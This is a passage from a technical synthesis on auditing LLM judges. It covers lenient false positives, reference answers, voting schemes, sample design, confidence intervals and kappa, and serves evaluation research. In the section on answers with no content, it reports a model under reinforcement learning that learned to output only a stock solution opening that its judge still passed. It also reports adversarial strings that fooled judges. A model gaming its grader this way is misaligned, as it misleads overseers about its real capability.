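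Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found that judges in three languages showed the same tendency to credit incorrect answers when they had no reference answer. They first tested each judge's knowledge of the task it was grading. Then they added the reference answer to the prompt, varied its position and counted how many verdicts changed. Adding it reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and human labels on a subset showed that the changes were generally improvements. The 85% is a maximum, so it doesn't indicate how many verdicts would change for a typical judge.

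These findings matter most for hard benchmarks, where false positives already inflate scores the most. If a question is also too hard for the judge and the judge has no reference answer, α is likely to rise too.

### When the reference misleads the judge

References help only if they are correct. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers supplied with their MT-Bench questions were wrong or reached the right result through invalid reasoning. With references that people had deliberately made wrong, agreement with human labels on questions GPT-4o could answer fell to a κ of 0.21, from 0.46 with no reference. An unrelated reference from another question did not lower agreement (κ = 0.50).

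Most of the extra errors with altered references were false negatives, because correct replies contradicted the reference. The judges still passed some correct replies, usually because they wrongly treated the reply as matching the reference, but sometimes because they identified the reference as wrong and overruled it. Dongryeol Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference with an incorrect name and found that scores became unreliable when the reference contradicted what the judge had learned in training. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a judge either to follow a wrong reference or to correct it.

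A correct reference can also mislead if it is only one of many good answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares this case with one where only a single answer is correct. On 500 pairs from a single-answer task, judges with the reference had a balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.919. Judges with relevant knowledge but no reference answer reached 0.852, and those with neither reached 0.645. The corresponding values of J, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, are 0.84, 0.70 and 0.29.

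The paper reports a false-positive rate of 0.044 for judges given the reference, but it counts a flagged error as a positive, so this rate is β in the notation used here. The balanced accuracy then implies an α of about 0.12. The paper adds that a low rate of flagging correct answers is easy to achieve in this test, because a correct answer repeats the reference.

In a test on 310 summaries, giving the judge a model summary as a reference led it to mark more correct sentences as errors. This evidence is weaker (p = 0.047 under strict scoring and 0.133 under generous scoring), but it fits how the tasks differ. A good summary can include a true statement that the reference omits, and a judge that treats every departure from the reference as an error will reject that statement.

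### Fourteen judges and 366 faulty programs

In *Beyond Consensus*, fourteen models fixed 366 incorrect Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments, and wrote feedback on the lines where the students went wrong. The same models then judged one another's feedback as well as their own. Feedback was invalid if it made an incorrect suggestion or referred to code that wasn't there.

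Each judge received the assignment, the student's program, the test results, and the corrected program and feedback that the other model had written. The prompt required the judge to list the student's mistakes, compare them with the fixes, and then label each piece of feedback "valid" or "invalid" with a short analysis. It also contained one complete example, about a student who had failed to swap two variables. The only corrected program the judge had came from the model it was judging, so it had no trusted answer to compare with.

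Human experts labelled all 5,973 pieces of feedback from six of the models and found 453 (7.6%) invalid. Extending an earlier dataset to cover five of these models took an estimated 200 person-hours. The rates given earlier, above 96% for recognising valid outputs and typically below 25% for catching invalid ones, come from these labels.

Overall accuracy hides this weakness. A judge that recognises 96% of valid feedback and catches 25% of invalid feedback is right about 91% of the time on this mix, while a judge that passes everything would be right 92% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest detection rate for invalid feedback, 53.5%, but the lowest recognition rate for valid feedback, 83.8%. It was less accurate on this mix than the first judge would be, but it was better at separating good feedback from bad, with a J of 0.37 compared with 0.21.

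*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found the same leniency in newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In that study, a critic model reads another model's answer and either agrees with it or objects. In three pairings of a stronger and a weaker model, critics endorsed a wrong answer at least five times as often as they objected to a correct one.

In the same study, when critics were right, they re-solved the problem and showed their work in 95% to 100% of reviews. False positives tended to come from checking too little. On coding problems, 35% to 70% of the judges' false positives involved running only test cases another model had already proposed in the debate, so an answer that failed only on other cases would pass the check.

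### Why a majority vote keeps the error

Evaluators often combine several judges, hoping that their errors will cancel out. A majority vote does this only if each judge is usually right about the outputs in question. If 14 judges each pass a wrong output with probability 0.75, roughly the rate in *Beyond Consensus*, and err independently, there is a 96% chance that at least eight of them pass it. The vote then makes a false positive more likely than using a single judge would.

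Real judges also share errors, and no voting rule can catch a wrong output that all the judges pass. If the 14 judges in this example erred independently, only 0.75¹⁴, or about 2%, of wrong outputs would get past all of them. In *Beyond Consensus*, every judge missed at least 26% of the invalid feedback.

*Checking the Checkers* also measured this overlap and found that nine leading judges together carried about as much information as two independent votes. For equally correlated judges, the usual formula for the effective number of votes is n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ], where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Two effective votes from nine judges would imply a ρ of about 0.44. Adding judges helps little at that level, since even an unlimited number would be worth only 1 / 0.44, or about 2.3 votes.

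The minority veto in *Beyond Consensus* is meant for judges that pass too many outputs. It fails an output if at least n judges call it invalid. With n = 4, the 14 judges caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% under a majority vote, and still recognised 95.5% of the valid feedback. The largest error in any model's estimated score was 2.8 points with the veto and 4.8 with the majority vote.

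The veto is also less sensitive to missing votes. About 9.7% of the judges' verdicts had no usable label, often because the judge had misquoted the feedback it was grading. The majority vote required eight votes for "valid", so each missing vote made valid feedback more likely to fail. Before the researchers repaired some of these records, the majority vote's largest error was 14.8 points. The veto counts only votes for "invalid", so the missing labels barely affected it.

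The veto estimates scores well mostly because its errors cancel out. About 92.4% of the feedback is valid, and the veto wrongly fails 4.5% of that, which lowers the measured pass rate by 4.2 points. It also wrongly passes 69.1% of the invalid feedback, which raises the rate by 5.2 points, so the measured rate is only about 1 point too high. If half of the feedback were invalid and the error rates stayed the same, the measured pass rate would be 82%, while the true rate would be 50%.

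Choosing n requires human labels, because the best threshold depends on how lenient the judges are. With n = 1, a single veto is enough to reject a piece of feedback. This rule would catch up to 74% of the invalid feedback, but it could also reject as much as 42% of the valid feedback, because all 14 judges agreed on only about 58% of it. The paper's most accurate scores come from a regression that estimates each judge's error rates from labelled data.

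Voting is more useful when the judges have a correct reference and are usually right. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), combining three judges with reference answers raised agreement with humans to a κ of 0.79. Voting did worse with rubrics in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026). The median score of three language models never beat the most accurate single judge, and it was 12.8 points less accurate on a collection of essays by English learners. This comparison somewhat favours the single judge, because the researchers used the same data to pick the best one.

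### Passing hard cases to another grader

Some evaluations use a simple grader first and send only some of the answers to a stronger one. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a program reads multiple-choice answers, and Claude Sonnet 5 rescores those that the program can't parse. If the program parses an answer but misreads it, the answer isn't sent to the model.

In a related design, a judge reviews every answer that a strict rule fails. Suppose the rule has an α of 0.01 and a β of 0.30, and the judge has an α of 0.15 and a β of 0.05. If their errors are independent, a correct answer fails only when both reject it, so β falls to 0.30 × 0.05, or 1.5%. A wrong answer passes if either accepts it, so α rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.15, or about 16%. The judge recovers correct answers that the rule failed, but the combination produces more false positives than either grader alone. In practice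 the judge may recover fewer correct answers than this, because answers that the rule fails could also be harder for the judge.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* keeps the first judge's verdict when that judge is confident and escalates the other cases. This saves money if confidence is a good guide to correctness, but it leaves confident mistakes in place. Escalating those as well might not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a cheaper judge called the Decider made 84 confident errors. The median answer from three language models was the same wrong one in 73 of those cases, so escalating to them would have corrected at most 11.

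### Answers with no content

An auditor can test a grader with replies that are certainly wrong because they contain no answer. Zhao and colleagues discovered the need for such a test by accident while training a model with a judge's verdicts as the reward. The model's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (short pieces of text) because it had learned to write only a stock phrase that introduces a solution. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept passing these replies even though it was given the reference answer.

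They then tried ten such replies on questions from five benchmarks. Some were punctuation marks or blank space, and the others were short openings with no solution after them, so any pass was a false positive. The table gives each grader's average false positive rate and its highest rate for any one reply on any one benchmark.

| Grader | Average false-positive rate | Worst false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
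| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a grader | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a grader with empty openings added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

GPT-4o passed replies that contained no words up to about 35% of the time, and it passed one of the openings even more often. Standard agreement tests did not reveal this. On 500 ordinary replies, agreement with human labels was high, with a κ of 0.90 for GPT-4o and 0.88 for Qwen2.5-72B.

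The researchers offer only a preliminary hypothesis about the cause. One explanation that fits much of their evidence is that the judge solves the question itself, finds that its own solution matches the reference, and reports a match without properly checking the reply. When they removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, fell from 87.6% to 0%. When they asked the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to reason step by step, which gives a judge more opportunity to solve the problem, and took a majority of five verdicts, its rate on the same benchmark rose from 12.8% to 87.6%.

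This is probably only part of the explanation. If it were all of it, judges should make fewer such errors on problems they can't solve. o1's average rate did fall, from 17.6% on school mathematics to 0.4% on hard competition problems, but Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 4.7% to 28.2%. Removing the question also helped much less on a set of general reasoning questions, where it lowered Qwen2.5-72B's rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

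To make a more robust grader, Zhao and colleagues started from 160,000 existing examples, each with a question, a reference, a reply and a verdict. They added 20,000 replies cut off after the first sentence, which usually introduced a solution without giving one, and labelled them all as fails. None of the ten test replies appeared in the added data. The last two rows of the table show that ordinary training as a grader removed most of the problem, and the added examples removed nearly all of the rest.

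A low rate on this test is weak evidence that a grader will reject plausible wrong answers. The retrained 7B grader was still wrong on 15.6% of VerifyBench's hard set, about the same as GPT-4o. An attacker might also find other strings that work. *Checking the Checkers* reports that strings found by searching a judge's own likely outputs raised false-positive rates above 90% on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. More realistic additions to a reply raised these rates to 27.5–58% for judges based on Llama and to at most 23% for those based on Qwen and Gemma.

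All the judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may have different rates. The synthesis, published in October 2026, still relies on the same figures for empty replies. An evaluator needs no human labels to measure how often a new judge passes empty replies, because blank replies are known to be wrong. If the judge passes none of 300 such replies, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 1%. The test is especially relevant when the model under study may produce broken or nearly empty text, as a strongly steered model can.

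### Grading related models

A judge that grades its own answers is likely to repeat the mistakes it made in writing them. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges had a higher average false-positive rate on their own replies than on those of other models, regardless of the reference they were given. The gap was largest when the judge had no reference or used its own answer as one. Using an expert's answer as the reference reduced both the gap and the overall error rates.

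A higher α doesn't prove that a judge favours its own style, although researchers usually call this self-preference. A model that wrongly treats a lease payment as an immediate expense may make that claim in its own reply and accept it when grading. It would then also pass other models' replies that contain the error. A fair test of favouritism would compare verdicts on replies from different models that contain the same mistake.

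Reference answers appear to reduce the bias, though the studies differ on how much remains. *Reference-Guided Verdict* found no significant self-preference among judges that had references. Its judges could also correctly grade questions they had failed to answer themselves, which agrees with Krumdick and colleagues' results for expert answers.

A judge may favor a related model's answers or under-credit them. The judge in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) was made by further training Qwen2.5-14B, one of the models it graded. In a comparison with human labels, it under-credited that model's free-text answers more than any other model's. Auditors therefore have to measure the direction of the bias for each pair of judge and model.

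*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* describes a way to test, without labelling every reply, whether judges are more lenient towards their own provider's models. It uses three judges from different providers and counts a verdict as lenient when one judge passes a reply that the other two fail. It then compares how often each judge is lenient towards its own provider's models and towards other models. This can show that a judge treats the two groups differently, but not which verdicts are wrong, because the other two judges may share an error.

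Models from different developers also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined 92 errors that one specialised judge made on HealthBench, a set of health conversations graded against rubrics. Three language models from other developers gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected by chance. Picking a judge from a different developer than the model under test therefore removes only some of the shared errors, and agreement between judges from different developers is weak evidence that a pass is correct.

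## Choosing which verdicts to check

Trusted labels cost much more than a judge's verdicts, so an auditor usually checks a few hundred outputs out of thousands. How the auditor picks them determines which error rates the audit can estimate. The table compares four ways of choosing outputs.

| Sample | What the raw counts estimate | What else the auditor needs to estimate α |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Precision, α, β and true accuracy | Nothing, if the sample contains enough wrong answers |
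| Balanced by the grader's verdict | Precision, and the share of fails that deserved to pass | The grader's pass rate on all outputs |
| Enriched with difficult cases | Error rates among the difficult cases | Each output's chance of selection, which must be above zero |
| Planted wrong answers | The share of planted answers that the grader passes | Evidence that the model's own mistakes are equally hard to spot |

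A random sample has about the same mix of right and wrong answers as the full set. This keeps the arithmetic simple but can leave very few wrong answers for estimating α. If 90% of the outputs are correct, a random sample of 200 contains about 20 wrong answers, and a grader with an α of 0.15 passes about three of them. Three errors in 20 are compatible with an α from 0.05 to 0.36.

To find out how a grader goes wrong, an auditor can concentrate on cases where errors are likely, such as outputs that get different verdicts on repeated runs. Suppose a grader passes 300 outputs, 60 of which get inconsistent verdicts when regraded. The auditor checks 50 of the 60 and finds 30 wrong passes, then checks 50 of the other 240 and finds 5. Pooling the two groups without weighting gives a precision of 65%. But each checked output represents 1.2 outputs in the inconsistent group and 4.8 in the other.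 The estimated number of wrong passes is therefore about 30 × 1.2 + 5 × 4.8 = 60 out of 300, which gives a precision of 80%. Checking only the inconsistent cases would have given an estimate of 40%. A study described below in the section on grader error that differs between conditions also found different precision in a hard-case audit and a representative one.

Planted answers let an auditor test a grader on hundreds of mistakes even if the model under test rarely makes any. The empty replies that Zhao and colleagues tried and the control essays in *GPBam* were both planted answers. An auditor can also plant more realistic mistakes, for example by changing a date in a correct reply. The result applies only to the kind of mistake planted, so a grader that rejects every changed date may still accept a reply based on a misreading of the question.

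### Recovering α from a balanced audit

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LongDS-Bench*, test AI agents on long data-analysis sessions. Their benchmark, LongDS, has 68 tasks containing 2,225 successive requests, each with a reference answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judges whether a reply agrees with the reference. To check the judge, three people labelled 450 replies, 150 each, without seeing its verdicts. By design, half of the replies were passes and half were fails. The reviewers overturned 22 of the 225 passes and 9 of the 225 fails. (The paper's table of results adds up to 229 passes and 221 fails, but this discrepancy changes the estimates below by less than half a point.)

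These counts give precision directly, since 203 of the 225 passes (about 90%) were right. The reviewers judged 238 replies wrong (22 passes and 216 fails), so the judge had passed 9.2% of the wrong replies in the sample. This figure equals α only if the judge passes half of all replies, because the researchers chose equal numbers of passes and fails for the sample.

To estimate α, the auditor scales each half of the sample to its real size. Suppose the judge passes 20% of 1,000 replies.

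1. Of the 200 passes, 22 / 225 are wrong, which is about 19.6 replies.
2. Of the 800 fails, 216 / 225 are rightly failed, which is 768 replies.
3. The wrong replies therefore number 787.6, and the judge passed 19.6 of them, so α is about 2.5%.

If the judge passes 80% of the replies, the same steps give 78.2 wrong passes and 192 right fails, so α is 78.2 / 270.2, or about 29%. In general, if w is the share of audited passes that are wrong, and f is the share of audited fails that deserved to pass,

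α = pw / [pw + (1 − p)(1 − f)],

and

β = (1 − p)f / [(1 − p)f + p(1 − w)].

| Grader's pass rate on all outputs | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5% | 15.1% |
| 41% | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 9.2% | 4.2% |
| 80% | 28.9% | 1.1% |

Each row describes a different grader that would produce the same audit counts. The rows don't show how one grader would behave on easier and harder benchmarks, because a grader's precision changes with the share of correct outputs. An auditor therefore can't use a precision of 90% measured on one benchmark to work out α on another.

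The 41% row is the closest to the real benchmark. The five models that Xu and colleagues tested scored between 32% and 48%, with a mean of 41%, so the judge's α was probably about 7%. This estimate is rough because the sample was also balanced across six subject areas of very different sizes. Sports has 3 of the 68 tasks but supplied 75 of the 450 replies, the same number as Geoscience, which has 19 tasks. A full correction would need the number of overturned verdicts in each area, but the paper gives only totals. Readers also can't tell from the totals whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was both the judge and one of the five models, was more lenient towards its own replies.

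Balancing by verdict helps most when the grader passes few outputs. At a pass rate of 20%, a random sample of 450 would contain about 90 passes, and only about 9 of them would be wrong. The balanced sample contained 225 passes, 22 of them wrong, which makes the margin of error on its estimate of α narrower by a factor of about 1.6. At a pass rate of 80%, a random sample would contain about 360 passes, so balancing would waste effort on fails if α were the main concern.

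### How many verdicts to check

Published audits are often small. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) placed invented facts in long texts by Balzac and tested whether four models could answer questions about them. GPT-5-mini graded 26,160 responses. One person labelled 60 of these, 20 for each of three question types, without seeing GPT-5-mini's grades, and agreed with it on 59 (98.3%).

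The usual margin of error for a percentage works badly this close to 100%. Here it would give a range from 95.1% to 101.6%. The Wilson interval avoids impossible values. It contains every true rate that a standard test at the 5% level would not reject, given the result. If q is the observed share and n is the number of checks, its limits are

[q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 59 of 60, the interval runs from about 91% to 99.7%, so the judge and this person could disagree on as many as 9% of all responses. If the quizzes reused the same 30 questions, as the paper's description suggests, the responses are not fully independent and the true range is wider.

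The audit provides much less evidence about false positives, because most of the responses were probably correct. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili don't say how many of the 60 were wrong. Average scores were about 92%, 86% and 85% on the three types of question, so a random sample of 20 responses from each type should include about seven in total that the judge failed. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili suggest that disagreement mainly involved partly correct answers that the judge had failed. If so, the judge passed none of the roughly seven wrong answers.

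A result of zero errors still leaves room for a substantial error rate. The chance that a grader passes none of n wrong answers is (1 − α)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on α is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

α = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the judge makes no errors on 60 wrong answers, the upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 5%, and with 300 it is about 1%. The shortcut is less accurate when there are very few wrong answers. For seven, the exact limit is 35%, so an audit with 98.3% agreement that includes only seven wrong answers is compatible with a judge that passes a third of all wrong answers.

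The n in this rule must count only wrong answers, because a grader can't produce a false positive on a correct answer. If 95 of 100 sampled outputs are correct and the grader makes no errors, the auditor has seen it reject only five wrong answers, and the exact upper limit on α is still 45%.

*Build an expert judge*, from Google's Chrome for Developers documentation, recommends small samples with good labels, and says that 30 careful labels by a specialist are worth far more than 300 by non-specialists. Thirty labels may be enough to reveal that a rubric is unclear, but they can't establish a low α. If 15 of the 30 outputs are wrong and the judge rejects all 15, its α could still be as high as 18%.

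An auditor can calculate the sample size from the precision required. Estimating an α of about 10% to within 5 percentage points takes about 138 wrong answers. If only 12% of outputs are wrong, as in the example from Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, a random sample would need about 1,150 outputs. Drawing more of the sample from the fails finds wrong answers faster but doesn't improve the estimate of α much, because all false positives are among the passes. In the LongDS audit, even with 225 passes checked, the 95% interval for the share that were wrong runs from 6.5% to 14.4%. At a pass rate of 41%, this corresponds to an α between about 4.5% and 9.4%, before allowing for uncertainty about the fails.

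### Rare failures at MagicSchool

When a grader looks for something rare, a random sample may contain no examples of it. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, had this problem with the graders that monitor its products. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describe how the company revised 21 of these graders. Each looks for one kind of fault, such as harmful content, a factual error or a reply that stops abruptly.

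In the paper, a positive is a flag that marks a reply as faulty, so false positives are acceptable replies that a judge wrongly failed. On a benchmark where correct answers count as positives, these would be false negatives.

When faults are rare, most flags can be false, as with the safety judge in Collot and colleagues' paper. Suppose 100 of 100,000 replies are faulty. If an evaluator flags all 100, along with 1% of the sound replies, only 9% of its flags are correct. At MagicSchool, 2.5 million evaluations over six months produced about 140,000 flags. A second language model re-examined the flags and failed to confirm 94% of them. The second model could also be wrong, so this figure shows that the flags were hard to reproduce but doesn't measure how many were false.

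The company made three changes:

- It ran the same judge up to five times on a reply and flagged the reply only if every run failed it.
- It chose a judge model separately for each evaluator.
- It rewrote rubrics so that only clear failures counted. The old rubric for flattery failed any reply with three or more phrases of strong praise, including warm feedback that also corrected the student's work. Under the new rubric, the number of phrases is no longer enough on its own.

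Rohlfs and colleagues measured the effect on 2,482 invented test cases. The old evaluators raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were genuine, a precision of 0.6%. The new ones raised 88, of which 43 were genuine, a precision of 49%. Reviewers labelled all 88 new flags by hand but used fixed rules to reject many of the old ones, possibly including some genuine flags. That could explain part of the increase in genuine flags from 24 to 43, but it is unlikely to explain the rise in precision, because even 43 genuine flags among the original 4,002 would give a precision of only 1.1%.

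The 49% may still be too optimistic for new cases, because the team tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases it used to measure them. The figure also leaves out five evaluators that checked whether replies followed long sets of instructions. The best versions of these still flagged 2% to 21% of the cases, and the company did not deploy them.

Checking only the flagged replies can't show how many faulty replies went unflagged. To measure this, the team used 570 planted failures, 12 to 79 per evaluator. It designed each to be an unmistakable example of one fault, had people confirm it, and discarded borderline cases. The new evaluators flagged all 570. Before the changes, 8 of the 21 evaluators had missed some, and the one for mathematical errors had flagged only 73% of its set.

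A perfect score is weaker evidence of a high detection rate when an evaluator had few planted cases. The 95% interval for the true detection rate extends down to 73.5% for the evaluator with 12 cases and to 95.4% for the one with 79. These limits are slightly lower than the 3/n rule gives because they come from a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% rather than 5% in the tail. The corresponding shortcut is 3.7/n.

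The planted set also can't measure the main drawback of requiring unanimous fails, which is that more subtle faults are missed. If each run catches a subtle fault 90% of the time and the runs err independently, all five runs catch it only 59% of the time. This loss doesn't show up with obvious faults, because nearly every run catches them. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge that the planted set doesn't estimate detection rates for moderate or borderline failures. They accept this limitation because analysts use the flags to decide on product changes, while a separate system moderates conversations in real time.

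On a correctness benchmark, the same voting rule, which passes an answer if any run passes it, would increase the false positives that inflate a score. If each run passes 15% of wrong answers (α = 0.15) and errors are independent, five runs would pass 56% of them. Repeated runs of one judge tend to make the same mistakes, so the real increase would probably be smaller.

### Hiding the verdict and fixing the sample in advance

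Reviewers who see the grader's verdict may accept it too easily. If they let wrong passes stand, the audit underestimates α. The LongDS reviewers therefore saw only the request, the reference answer and the reply, not the judge's verdict or explanation.

Another part of the same study gives some idea of how much seeing an automated label influences reviewers. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had assigned an error type to each of 3,207 incorrect replies. When people classified 200 of these replies without seeing Codex's label, they agreed with it 81.5% of the time. When they saw the label and its supporting evidence for another 200 and judged whether the label was appropriate, agreement was 89%. The 7.5-point gap can't be attributed to bias alone because the samples were different. But Xu and colleagues deliberately included hard-to-classify cases in the second sample, which should have lowered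 agreement.

Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given* describes a controlled experiment that supports the same precaution. Crowdworkers did subjective labelling tasks with and without suggestions from a model. The suggestions didn't make the workers faster, but did make them more confident and pulled their labels towards the model's. The same model scored higher when the researchers later tested it against those labels.

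The auditor should also decide on the sample size and selection method before reading any outputs. Otherwise the auditor can easily stop after a reassuring run of results or replace a sample that looks unlucky. Suppose a grader accepts 10% of wrong answers (α = 10%) and the auditor checks its verdicts on 20 wrong answers. The grader has a 12% chance of rejecting all 20. If the auditor can draw up to three such samples and report the best, the chance of finding one with no errors rises to 32%. Removing ambiguous outputs after seeing which verdicts they would overturn can distort the result in the same way.

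An auditor can't get an unbiased estimate of the grader's error rate from outputs used to improve its prompt. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* recommends revising the prompt until the judge's verdicts consistently match the human labels, then testing the judge on new inputs. MagicSchool's evaluators did not have this second test. An auditor with 400 labelled outputs could set aside a random half before starting on the prompt.

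### When to repeat the audit

An audit applies to a particular combination of judge model, prompt and outputs. At MagicSchool, a supplier's upgrade to one judge model lowered the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a single day, and the company spent time confirming that its products had not become worse. A change that large is easy to notice, but a team could easily mistake a three-point drop from an upgrade for a small decline in the model being tested.

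Adding a criterion to a grading prompt may also raise the false-positive rate on criteria that haven't changed. In *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked judge models whether replies broke a rule, first with the rule on its own and then as part of a longer list. One reply said that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec, a long document of rules for model behaviour that includes this one. When a judge's two verdicts on a rule conflicted, the one given with the longer list was almost always more lenient, and such conflicts became more common as the list grew.

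Google's October 2026 guidance on auditing judges includes checks that can help a team notice such changes. As Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, it has three parts:

- **Internal stability.** The team gives the judge the same output several times and measures how much its scores vary. Large swings suggest that the rubric is ambiguous.
- **Validation against people.** The team compares the judge with human experts using a chance-corrected measure such as Cohen's kappa. Plain agreement can make a lenient judge look accurate if most of the outputs are valid.
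- **Several judges.** The team can give each judge a single criterion, so that polished writing doesn't affect the score for accuracy. It can also run at least two models on the same output and watch for their scores to diverge.

Only the comparison with people provides evidence about how often the judge is wrong, because a perfectly stable judge can make the same mistake every time, and two judges can share a mistake. Kappa corrects for chance agreement but still depends on the sample's composition. A grader with an α of 0.15 and a β of 0.05 has a kappa of 0.80 if half of the outputs are correct, but 0.58 if 95% are. An audit should therefore report all four counts and how it selected the verdicts, so that readers can calculate α themselves.

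The stability and multiple-judge checks need no human labels, so a team can run them often and repeat the full audit if the results change suddenly. If only the judge or its prompt has changed, and the rule for what should pass is the same, the team can regrade the old outputs with the new judge and recalculate α using the existing labels. If the original sample was balanced by verdict, the weights must still come from the old judge's verdicts, because those determined each output's chance of selection. If the model under test has changed, the old outputs no longer represent its mistakes, so the auditor needs a new sample.

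## Human labels as the standard for a grader

An audit treats human labels as the truth, so it counts every labelling mistake as a mistake by the grader. This can badly distort α when wrong answers are rare. Suppose a grader makes no errors on 1,000 answers, 900 of which are correct, and a person labels them all with a random error rate of 4%. The person marks 36 correct answers as wrong and 4 wrong answers as correct, so 132 answers are labelled wrong in total. The grader passed 36 of those 132, so the audit reports an α of 27% when the true value is 0.

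### Making the labels

The knowledge a labeller needs depends on the task. When a short answer comes with a reference, careful reading is usually enough. For *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026), two people compared 400 such answers with their references without seeing the grader's labels. Labelling long technical answers requires experts. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses BioTAQ, a set of 48 answers about biology techniques. Three biologists with doctorates had scored each answer against 1 to 22 criteria, and RAND averaged their scores.

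Human labels can reveal only the errors that the labellers' instructions count as errors. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, used GPT-4o to grade answers to trivia, medical and other factual questions. They prompted it to pass an answer if "ANY part" of it agreed with the correct one. Two of the researchers then labelled 235 answers by the same criteria. A reply that names two footballers, one of them right, would probably pass, and the human labels would agree with the grader. Such labels show whether a grader follows its instructions, but not whether the instructions are too lenient. To find that out, people have to label for the property that the score is supposed to measure.

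Practice also helps labellers apply a rule consistently. Before RAND's non-expert graders scored school essays, they worked through eight training questions and saw the expert score for each.

Having more than one person label each output reduces the effect of slips. In the example above, suppose a second person labels every answer with the same error rate, and a third settles their disagreements. If the three make mistakes independently, the share of wrong labels falls from 4% to about 0.5%, and the perfect grader's apparent α falls from 27% to about 4%. The third person reads only about 77 of the 1,000 answers.

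One shortcut is to re-read only the answers on which the grader and a single labeller disagree. This corrects labelling mistakes that make the grader look worse but misses those that make it look better, such as when both pass a wrong answer, so the estimate of α is too low. The third person should instead settle disagreements between the labellers, without knowing the grader's verdict.

Some researchers discard answers that human labelers disagree on, as Krumdick and colleagues did with 164 of their 1,200 answers. The remaining labels are more reliable, but the discarded answers are probably also harder for the grader to judge, so an α measured on the rest may be too low for the full set.

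### What agreement and kappa hide

Most validations report the share of outputs on which the grader and a person agree. If 900 of 1,000 answers are correct and the grader passes everything, agreement is 90%, but α is 100% because the grader has passed all 100 wrong answers.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement we would expect if the grader and the person kept their own pass rates but chose at random which answers to pass. In the example, the grader passes 100% of answers and the person passes 90%. So pₑ = 1.0 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, and κ is 0.

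A grader that passes everything gets a kappa of zero, but kappa doesn't distinguish wrong passes from wrong fails. The table compares two graders on 1,000 answers, half of them correct.

| Grader | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers failed | Agreement | κ | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 100 | 0 | 90% | 0.80 | 20% | 0% |
| Strict | 0 | 100 | 90% | 0.80 | 0% | 20% |

Researchers often call a kappa just below 0.80 "substantial" agreement and one just above 0.80 "almost perfect". The lenient grader in the table has a kappa of about 0.80, yet it passes one in five wrong answers.

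In the notation used here, kappa is

κ = 2θ(1 − θ)J / [p(1 − θ) + θ(1 − p)].

A reader therefore can't calculate α from κ alone. If a paper also reports the grader's pass rate p and the human pass rate θ, the reader can solve this equation for J and calculate α = p − Jθ.

### Leniency in HumorBench

*Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh et al., 2025) does report the two error rates separately. In its benchmark, HumorBench, models explain the jokes in cartoon captions. Each caption has one to three "elements", facts that a correct explanation must include. In one cartoon, a politician in a forest tells an audience of animals, "As a weasel, I need your vote." One element is that "weasel" means both the animal and an insult for politicians. GPT-4o decides whether an explanation covers each element.

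The researchers wrote 655 elements. They ran the grader ten times on sample explanations, then rewrote or removed elements that got conflicting verdicts more than 30% of the time. They repeated this until few elements were inconsistent, which left 499. A former chief cartoon editor of the *New Yorker* reviewed 30 of the elements and found them all fair. This process removes vague elements but can't catch mistakes the grader makes consistently.

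To measure the grader's errors, they collected 300 expert judgements on explanations from three models.

| Model that wrote the explanations | Accuracy of the grader | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 10.0% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 14.8% | 5.5% |
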